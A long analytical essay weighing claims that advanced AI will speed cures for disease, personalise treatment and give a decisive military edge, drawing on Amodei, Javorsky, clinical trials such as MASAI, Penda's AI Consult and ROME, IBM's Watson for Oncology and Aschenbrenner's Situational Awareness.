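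The CRISPR example comes from a list of ideas that worked. For every overlooked discovery, there may have been dozens of ideas that looked just as promising but failed, and researchers could tell them apart only by doing the experiments. If so, AI would give researchers more ideas to test, but they would still have to wait for the results. Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess, as he says.

Some evidence for his view arrived in September 2026. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes, which is the kind of discovery the essay describes. The history of CRISPR suggests how long it might take to turn such a discovery into a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment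 based on it in late 2023, for inherited blood disorders each caused by faults in a single gene.

### Javorsky's case against it

The most detailed reply to Amodei is *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* by Emilia Javorsky (2026), a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. She argues that a lack of intelligence was never the main obstacle to curing cancer. She supports AI built for specific medical tasks, such as finding breast cancer in scans or predicting whether a drug will be toxic, but disputes that superintelligence is the way to cure cancer.

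She begins with the growth of medical knowledge, which by some estimates took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020. Yet she says cancer mortality and the number of new drugs have hardly changed. When doctors found her father's oesophageal cancer, about 20% of patients with the disease survived five years. Fourteen years later, the figure was 21.9%.

She overstates this. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. American regulators approved about twice as many new drugs a year in the early 2020s as in the 2000s. These gains are tiny compared with the growth in published research, so she is right that more knowledge doesn't automatically bring more cures. But Amodei's argument is about having better scientists, which is different from publishing more papers.

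Her point about laboratories is harder to answer. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said there are already more scientists than anyone can supply with benches, equipment and patients. If good experiments already lack funding, a million AI scientists would add to the backlog. Amodei would have to show that these AI scientists could pick out the few experiments worth doing, or find much cheaper ways to do them.

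Javorsky's other evidence concerns data, biology and incentives.

**Data.** AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because scientists around the world had spent decades collecting known shapes in a public database. Cancer research has no comparable database. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, the United States has no shared national collection of cancer data, and as many as 70% of biomedical findings fail when other researchers repeat the work. A model trained on this data will learn its errors too. An AI that ran its own experiments could gradually produce better data, as Amodei suggests, but some of the most useful data comes from following people for many years. UK Biobank, which Javorsky holds up as a model, has tracked 500,000 people for about 20 years to see who becomes ill.

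The human body, unlike chess or physics, doesn't have known rules. Javorsky says that computers covering the whole Earth would take as long as the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week. A full simulation may not be necessary, though, since AlphaFold succeeded in predicting protein structures without simulating how a protein folds atom by atom. Javorsky's figures on animal tests matter more. She says 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people, so a model could become very good at predicting what happens in mice and still be little help to patients.

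**Incentives.** Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and tested in 2020, has not reached patients. Javorsky blames the market, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve and companies earn little from them. But the early tests were in cells and mice, so halicin might also have failed in people. The argument doesn't fit cancer well, because a successful cancer drug can be extremely profitable. Merck's Keytruda, the drug used in the melanoma vaccine trials, has sales of well over $20 billion a year.

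She also compares the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the $540 billion that she expects companies to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But investors who gave up on AI wouldn't necessarily put their money into cancer research. And if companies are building data centres mainly to sell software, little of the money is meant for curing cancer. The comparison is a stronger objection to politicians who defend the spending by saying it will cure cancer.

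Javorsky and Amodei agree more about what medicine needs than either suggests. Both want laboratory models that better predict what will happen in people. They also want biomarkers, which are measurements, such as the level of a substance in the blood, that show early whether a treatment is working. Javorsky thinks people should fund this work now and use existing AI to do it, while Amodei expects powerful AI to do much of it.

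The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes a position between them. In *F Cancer*, he agrees with Javorsky that markets and institutions block many drugs, and calls Amodei's hopes of doubling the human lifespan deluded. But he thinks Javorsky underrates the need for better algorithms. He quotes David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that general AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because their makers trained them on human language. If Marcus is right, better AI would make a large difference, and the dispute is about how soon it will come. Ricks was describing the models of early 2026, though, and Claude's discovery that September makes his complaint less convincing.

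### How much time faster discovery would save

Other critics dispute the timeline. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Drug company executives object more narrowly that AI cannot bypass the long process of development, trials and approval, according to Shrivastav (2026) in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*.

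A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that AI accelerates, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four for discovery and laboratory work and eight for trials and approval. The eight years are consistent with OpenAI's figure of nearly 7.5 years for the average length of trials. If AI makes discovery and laboratory work ten times faster, *p* is one third and *s* is 10. The speed-up is then 1/(0.667 + 0.033), or about 1.4, and the drug takes 8.4 years.

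| Scenario | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Discovery takes no time at all | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials twice as fast | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and approval in one year | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

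The third row shows that even an AI that found the perfect molecule instantly would save only a third of the time. The formula also applies to smaller claims. Anthropic's founders told investors that its AI can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If that saved three months out of 12 years, the drug would arrive about 2% sooner.

The video's deadline is November 2036. A drug that takes 8.4 years to develop would have to be started by mid-2028 to reach its first patients by then, and one that takes 12 years would have had to be started by late 2024. Ending a disease takes longer than approving a drug, because doctors have to reach the patients and the drug has to work in nearly all of them. So if trials keep their present length, most of the drugs that could make Amodei right are already in development or will be within two years.

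So the promise depends on shorter trials, which Amodei argues are possible. He says many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need huge studies to tell such a small benefit from chance. When a treatment works very well, the benefit shows up quickly and regulators move faster, as they did when they authorised the COVID-19 vaccines after about nine months. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce drugs that work this well, and thinks about a year from start to finish would then be realistic.

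The statistics support him on the size of trials. A cancer trial needs to record enough events, such as relapses or deaths, to show whether a drug works. With two equal groups and the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed is about 42 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. A drug that cuts the rate of relapse by 20% needs about 840 events, one that cuts it by half needs 88, and one that cuts it by 80% needs about 16.

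The formula also shows the value of knowing whom a drug helps. Suppose a drug halves the relapse rate in 30% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average reduction is about 15%, and a trial that enrolled everybody would need roughly 1,600 events to detect it, while a trial that enrolled only the patients it helps would need 88. Javorsky complains that regulators still work with rules from 1962, which suit a single drug with a single average result, and that good drugs can fail as a result. An AI that could identify the right patients in advance would reduce the problem considerably.

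But even 16 relapses take time to happen. Javorsky points out that people who caught COVID-19 fell ill within days, while most cancer and Alzheimer's trials have to follow patients for five or six years. Researchers had also worked on mRNA for more than a decade before the pandemic, so the nine months covered only the last stage of the work. Even the melanoma vaccine trial, where the effect was large, needed a median of two years of follow-up on top of the time to enrol patients. For a pill that prevents Alzheimer's in healthy people of 50, the wait could be 20 years.

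A reliable biomarker could greatly shorten trials of preventive drugs. If a blood test six months into a trial predicted who would develop Alzheimer's at 75, researchers would not have to wait for the disease to appear. To trust the test, though, they would first have to show that people whose results improved stayed healthy. Old blood samples might provide some of that evidence, but probably not all of it. One year from start to finish looks plausible for a drug that shrinks tumours dramatically, but very unlikely for one that prevents a slow disease.

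### More drugs that work

AI could increase the number of drugs that succeed even if trials stay slow. Amdahl's law only concerns how long each drug takes, and Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* criticises Amodei for conflating this with how many drugs succeed. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials prove safe and effective, and most AI projects in biology try to raise that figure. If it rose to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would take just as long.

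Testing drugs in parallel adds to the gain. If companies test ten drugs for a disease at once and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 89%. This is the strongest form of Amodei's case, because it doesn't require trials in patients to run faster.

The calculation assumes that the drugs fail for unrelated reasons, but they often fail for the same reason. Nearly all the Alzheimer's drugs that companies developed over many years to clear a protein called beta-amyloid from the brain failed or helped only a little. Ten more drugs with the same aim would have added almost nothing to the chance of success. Parallel trials also need patients, and Javorsky notes that patients can't be manufactured. Asimov Press adds that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can propose much better drugs.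 So faster and better-run trials may have to come first.

Researchers have begun to measure whether drugs found with AI succeed more often. Jayatunga and colleagues published an early count in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024, covering trials finished by the end of 2023. The industry averages below come from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, which studied trials from 2011 to 2020.

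| Stage | What it mainly tests | Industry average | Drugs found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety, in a small group | 52% succeed | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase 2 | Early signs that the drug works | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 | Benefit, in a large group | 58% | Too few to count |

The impressive phase 1 result suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which agrees with Javorsky's praise for software that predicts toxicity. The advantage is unclear in phase 2, where most drugs fail, usually because the theory of the disease was wrong. With only ten drugs, a true phase 2 success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% would fit the data. AI companies may also have chosen easier targets. If drugs found with AI kept their phase 1 and phase 2 success rates and did as well as others from phase 3 onwards, about 18% would reach approval, compared with 8% across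 the industry. Doubling the yield of drug research would be a major achievement, but it is far from the tenfold acceleration in the essay.

The best-known of these drugs is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect. Insilico says it got from target to molecule in about 18 months. The first two rounds of trials then took nearly three years.

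Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. At the end of 2025, the Japanese company Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

AI has also helped find a new use for an old drug. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to search the medical literature and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a treatment for COVID-19. In a randomised trial of more than 8,000 hospital patients in Britain, 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. American regulators approved the new use in 2022. Doctors might have thought of baricitinib anyway, since they were already trying similar drugs. The drug reached patients quickly because Eli Lilly had spent years testing it for arthritis,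 so doctors already knew the dose and the main side effects.

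## Treatment fitted to the individual patient

New drugs take years to reach patients, so AI might help sooner by choosing better among the treatments that doctors already have. People usually call this personalised medicine. Apart from vaccines made for one patient, the phrase covers at least four things:

| Meaning | What the system takes in | What it returns | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
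| Choosing a drug by genes | DNA from the tumour, or the patient's inherited genes | Relevant mutations and the drugs that fit them | Longer survival, or fewer harmful side effects |
| Predicting risk | Scans, blood tests, family history | A score for how likely this person is to have or get a disease | Fewer advanced cases and deaths |
| Adjusting treatment over time | Repeated measurements, such as blood sugar | The next dose | Fewer complications |
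| Advice based on the patient's record | Notes, test results, prescriptions | A warning, diagnosis or suggested treatment | Fewer treatment failures, hospital stays and deaths |

Some of this already works with little or no AI. Inherited genes affect how quickly the body breaks down many drugs, so a standard dose can be too high for one patient and too low for another. In the PREPARE trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2023, doctors in seven European countries used a 12-gene test to adjust prescriptions. The software needed for this is little more than a lookup table. Among patients whose genes warranted a change, 21% had a significant side effect, compared with 28% of similar patients on ordinary prescriptions. The gap was about as large across all patients, including those whose genes warranted no change, so some of it probably arose because patients and doctors knew who had taken the test.

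Insulin pumps are the best example of adjusting treatment over time. A pump connected to a glucose sensor can recalculate the dose every few minutes. In a six-month randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019, those with an automatic pump kept their blood sugar in the target range 71% of the time, compared with 59% for the others. Software can do this well because the sensor quickly shows whether the last dose was right, whereas a cancer doctor may have to wait two months for the next scan to see whether a treatment is working.

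### Watson for Oncology

Ellison's idea was to give doctors on reservations the advice of a Memorial Sloan Kettering specialist. IBM had already sold almost exactly that in the 2010s as Watson for Oncology.

IBM's Watson computer became famous for beating the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, warned colleagues that his team had built it to predict answers in a trivia game and that it might fail a second-grade reading test. Another IBM scientist, Martin Kohn, suggested starting with something narrow, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug. But IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, wanted a "moon shot" in health care, and the company began with cancer.

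*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT published in Scientific American, reports that hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse typed in each patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The system returned relevant research papers and a list of treatments, with its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red.

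An IBM sales representative said Watson could find "even new approaches" to cancer care in large amounts of data. But its recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told IBM's engineers which treatment they preferred for each kind of patient. At a session on bladder cancer, the doctors had to rate treatments by colour for patients in whom six rounds of chemotherapy had failed, although they had little evidence about which was best. They trained the system on their own preferences, not on whether patients lived or died, so at best it could equal them. After nearly six years it covered seven types of cancer, and the trainers struggled to update it when guidelines changed.

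Hospitals mostly tested Watson by checking how often it agreed with their own doctors. A Danish hospital found agreement in about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, advanced cancers and hospitals that couldn't easily get the recommended drugs.

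Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of a system that is supposed to improve care. When Watson recommended what the doctors had chosen, the patient got the treatment they would have had anyway, and when it recommended something else, these studies couldn't show which choice was right. IBM ran no clinical trial. Two good oncologists can choose different drugs and get similar results, and it takes a trial to detect a difference that small. Andrew Norden, then IBM's deputy health chief, asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes, but parachutes don't need one, because nearly everyone who jumps from a plane without a parachute dies.

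In June and July 2017, Norden presented slides listing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to Healthcare Dive. Fortune (2018) reported that IBM and the hospital had trained the system on hypothetical patients rather than real ones, and that no patients had been harmed. IBM disputed the account. IBM shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its health data business, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). It had spent over $4 billion buying companies for that business.

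People often confuse Watson for Oncology with a separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62 million over four years on a Watson-based adviser and then abandoned it. CIO notes that the university's audit looked only at contracts and purchasing, so it provides little evidence about the technology. But according to Lohr, the system also had trouble interpreting doctors' notes and lost access to patients' data when the hospital changed its record software.

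Today's language models read messy notes far better than Watson did, and they don't need separate training for each cancer. Much of what made IBM's effort fail is therefore no longer a serious obstacle. But a hospital still can't tell from fluent, plausible advice whether its patients will do better.

### AI in breast screening

Some of the best evidence on AI in medicine comes from Swedish breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared this double reading with AI-supported screening in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their MASAI trial, which finished enrolling in December 2022, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI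 gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

The researchers were mainly interested in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These are often aggressive, and a better screening programme should result in fewer of them.

| | With AI | Double reading |
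|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The press announcement, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), stated that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the statistics support. The difference was 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed that AI was no more than 20% worse, as they had set out to do. Aggressive types of interval cancer also fell, from 59 to 43, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

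It is clearer that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening, 76 more in all. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the AI group had 65 more cancers overall. Since the women were randomly assigned, the groups probably started with about the same amount of cancer. Many of the additional tumours would probably have been found later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The next round of screening should help to distinguish these cases, because radiologists should find fewer tumours in the AI group if AI helped them catch some early. The trial has not shown whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

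An interim analysis found that AI cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%, which matters in countries with too few radiologists. A radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists. All the radiologists had at least moderate experience, and all the clinics used the same AI system and type of scanner, so other programmes may get different results.

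### Language models in the clinic

Language models do well on written medical cases, but people may not get equally good advice from them in practice. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomised study in which members of the public decided what to do in ten medical scenarios. Given the full scenarios, the chatbots identified the condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots did so at most about a third of the time, no better than people who used a web search or other ordinary methods. The chatbot users often left out important details and had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

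Clinicians might do better because they know which details matter. OpenAI tested this with Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at several points during the visit. The tool then shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a safety problem that the officer has to look at before continuing. In an earlier version, officers had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

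*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

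A team mostly from outside both organisations then ran a randomised trial in the same network. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers by chance to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their results separate good advice, better decisions and better health:

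| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice sound? | Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| Did officers make better decisions? | The odds that experts would approve of the treatment plan were 71% higher with AI |
| Were patients healthier? | Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, no significant difference |

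The last result looks slightly worse for AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The AI group's patients were spread differently across the 16 clinics, and more of them had probably gone to clinics where treatment failed more often. The adjusted result could still be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. A small benefit from AI is quite possible, but a large one is unlikely.

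Better plans might not have led to healthier patients for several reasons. Officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts, and the experts judged 72% of their responses to the alerts unjustified. Some habits hardly changed, and about three quarters of the feverish patients whose prescriptions the researchers checked got antibiotics with or without AI. The experts also assessed decisions from written notes, so the officers may have improved their notes more than their care. Penda's care was already fairly good, because an earlier system of simple computer reminders had raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

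The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a small benefit. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so AI could help only the remaining 2%. Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which prevents strokes years later. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital stays.

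The model costs only four cents per patient to run, though, so the tool doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which more than covers that cost, but not the cost of building and maintaining the system. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but 92% of the alerts were already sound, so Penda might gain more by getting officers to act on them.

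### Matching drugs to a tumour's genes

Matching a drug to a patient works best when one mutation drives the tumour and the drug blocks its effect. Some lung cancers have a mutation in the EGFR gene. In the ADAURA trial, patients with such tumours took the drug osimertinib or a placebo after surgery. Five years later, 88% of those on the drug were alive, compared with 78% of those on placebo. This is strong evidence that choosing a drug by the tumour's genes can lengthen lives, but doctors need only a genetic test to identify these patients.

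It is harder to search hundreds of genes in many kinds of cancer for anything that an existing drug might target. *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* (2025) reports on ROME, an Italian trial of this approach. Researchers sequenced the tumours of 1,794 patients whose cancer had spread and had grown despite earlier treatment. A panel of specialists met weekly to look for suitable drugs, and the researchers randomly assigned 400 patients to a matched drug or standard treatment.

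Tumours shrank substantially in 17.5% of patients on matched drugs and 10% of the comparison group. After a year, the cancer had not grown in 22% of the matched group and 8% of the comparison group. Median survival was 9.1 months in the matched group and 7.9 months in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. But more than half of the comparison group switched to a matched drug when their cancer grew, which may have hidden a survival benefit.

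The panel found a suitable drug in the trial for about 24% of the patients it screened. Since matching raised the response rate by 7.5 percentage points, only about two in every 100 people screened would have a tumour shrink because of it. (The sequencing also led some other patients to drugs that regulators had already approved for their cancer.) AI might raise that number by predicting which mutations matter. AACR (2025) reports that patients did better when tissue and blood tests found the same mutation, which suggests that better selection helps. The ROME trial tested the judgement of a human panel, but in April 2026 Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported on plans to analyse its data with an AI company's platform.

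### Why individual benefit is hard to prove

Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The tool may well have made the difference, but nobody can know, because another clinician might have heard the murmur a month later.

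A randomised trial gets around this by comparing groups, but it measures only the average effect. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients recover with a drug and 20 out of 100 without it. The drug may have helped ten people and harmed nobody, or it may have cured 30 who would otherwise have stayed ill and stopped 20 others from recovering on their own. The trial results would be the same either way. In the second case, a model that gave the drug only to the right people could raise the number of recoveries from 30 to 50. In the first, it couldn't raise the number, though it could spare the other patients an unnecessary drug. So an ordinary trial can't show how much patients could gain from personalised treatment.

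Researchers can look for patterns in subgroups, but the subgroups quickly become too small. A trial needs about 780 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 20%. If a model sorts patients into ten types, the trial would need about 7,800 to have the same chance in each type. Searching through subgroups also produces false positives. If a drug does nothing and researchers test it in ten subgroups, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant effect.

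ROME has examples of both problems. Fourteen patients had a mutation in the BRAF gene, and the nine on matched drugs had a 93% lower risk of their cancer growing or of dying. But with so few patients, the true reduction could be anywhere from 33% to 99%. Among the 40 patients with breast cancer, tumours shrank in seven of the 20 on standard treatment and four of the 20 on matched drugs. Concluding from this that matching harms people with breast cancer would be a mistake, and giving doctors a precise figure for BRAF would be nearly as risky.

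A patient with a stable condition such as chronic pain can switch back and forth between a drug and a placebo, in random order, to see which works better. This doesn't work if the treatment is surgery or the disease keeps getting worse. In those cases, researchers can randomly assign some patients to treatment picked by a model and others to treatment picked in the usual way. They would learn whether the model's choices are better on average, but not which patients the model helped.

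### Which promises researchers have tested

The MASAI and Penda researchers each chose an outcome, a time limit and a comparison group in advance, so their results could have proved them wrong. MASAI supports using AI to save radiologists' time and find more cancers, and the Penda trial supports using a language model to improve clinicians' plans. Neither trial has shown that patients live longer. The survival benefit from matching drugs to well-understood mutations is much better established, but AI has contributed little to it.

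The most ambitious version of personalised medicine is a model that reads a patient's genome, scans and history and picks the treatment most likely to help that person. Its promoters have rarely said which patients it would help, how much or by when. They could promise, for example, that people with advanced lung cancer will live a median of 15 months instead of 12 if their doctors use the model. A trial would have to record about 840 deaths to test that, so it would need a thousand or more patients and a few years, which is a normal size for a late-stage cancer trial.

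## Military advantage from advanced AI

In its Stargate announcement, OpenAI also promised "a strategic capability" to protect America and its allies, but didn't say what it was. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had been far more explicit in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence soon after. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes his view that superintelligence would provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". As Lawfare pointed out, Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in being believed, since he was also raising millions for an investment fund based on the same ideas.

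### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and tank sights.

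He expects billions of automated scientists to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, being two or three years ahead in AI would equal 20 or 30 years of weapons research. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be enough if AI is by then rapidly improving itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in any non-nuclear war, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also disarm their nuclear forces, leaving them at its mercy.

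Together, these works name four ways AI would produce the advantage. The table applies the four tests of a promise to each.

| Route | Outcome | Measure | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster weapons research | A century of military progress in under ten years | None: nobody has defined a year's worth of progress | Within years of superintelligence | AI scientists invent the weapons; testing them gets little attention |
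| Cyber operations | An enemy's forces or infrastructure stop working | Possible: which systems fail, and for how long | None | AI finds and uses flaws in software |
| Autonomous forces | Drone swarms and robot armies | Possible: numbers of drones and interceptors | At most ten years for the economic lead behind them | Robot factories multiply, once somebody has solved robotics |
| Better decisions | Commanders act faster and on more information | None | None | AI sifts sensor data faster than officers can |

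None of the four routes passes every test. The cyber route comes closest, because people can already check whether AI finds serious security flaws. Aschenbrenner's dates mostly depend on when AGI arrives, so they will slip if it is late. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that the forecasts Aschenbrenner put dates on have held up better for computing and energy than for politics. This matters here because a military advantage depends on how governments respond.

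The claim that advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence is the most demanding. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of interceptors for every missile that gets through. All of this would have to work the first time. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% per launcher, the chance rises to 90%. Missile defences might stop missiles from the surviving launchers, but a leader would risk losing whole cities if the systems failed, and nobody could realistically rehearse using them beforehand.

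AI could still weaken nuclear deterrence without making such an attack safe. *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the technology would be 50 years ahead of what the newest American missile submarines were expected to face at the end of their service. That would alarm any country that hides its missiles at sea. But Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have made very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

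### Factories, rivals and politics

The Gulf War is weaker evidence for the military advantage of better technology than Aschenbrenner suggests. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that superior weapons were so devastating because Iraqi troops also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. American marines in 1960s tanks also had very low losses. A better-trained army with Iraq's equipment would probably have done much more damage.

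To gain an advantage from a new weapon, a country must also produce it and use it well. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. They concede that even if superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, how fast a country could build it might depend on the factories it already had. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build more factories, but those robots need metals, chips and electricity, and somebody has to build the first generation.

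A writer in Small Wars Journal thinks this objection is exaggerated. Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, so the United States could make hundreds of millions without AGI. This argument is good for small drones, though many countries buy the parts from China, which could stop selling them in a war. It is weaker for submarines or large interceptors, which take years to build. It also weakens the case for a decisive advantage from AGI, because a rival with large factories could make those drones too.

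Armed forces then have to learn to use what they buy. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. He compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

Rivals would also act before they were overtaken. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, from American companies with poor security. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival control over them, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a decisive advantage would be harder to get because rivals would attack projects that seemed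 close to achieving it.

How strongly rivals would react depends on how suddenly AI's military benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues reason that if the benefits appear gradually, a country that is behind has little to gain by attacking, since it can live with the gap. Sudden benefits that would leave that country defenceless promise the leader the most, but they are also the most dangerous for the leader because they make an early attack more tempting.

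In a critique for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Georgia Tech security scholar Lindsay disputes the idea that superior intelligence wins wars. Militaries observe, interpret, decide and act. Sensors already do much of the observing and automated weapons some of the acting, but he thinks interpreting and deciding still depend on human judgement, including about what the war is for. He expects leaders who overestimate AI to end up in long wars that AI does not win for them.

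He also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which is far too confident, but his point about war aims doesn't depend on that forecast. The United States had a much larger technological lead over the Taliban than over Iraq in 1991, yet the Taliban won after 20 years. An opinion article in Common Dreams describes the same problem in the 2026 war with Iran, arguing that occupying an Iranian island would not bring down American petrol prices because Iran could keep bombarding the troops and disrupting shipping. A superintelligent adviser might have warned against some of these wars, but the warning would have helped only if politicians had acted on it.

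### AI that armed forces already use

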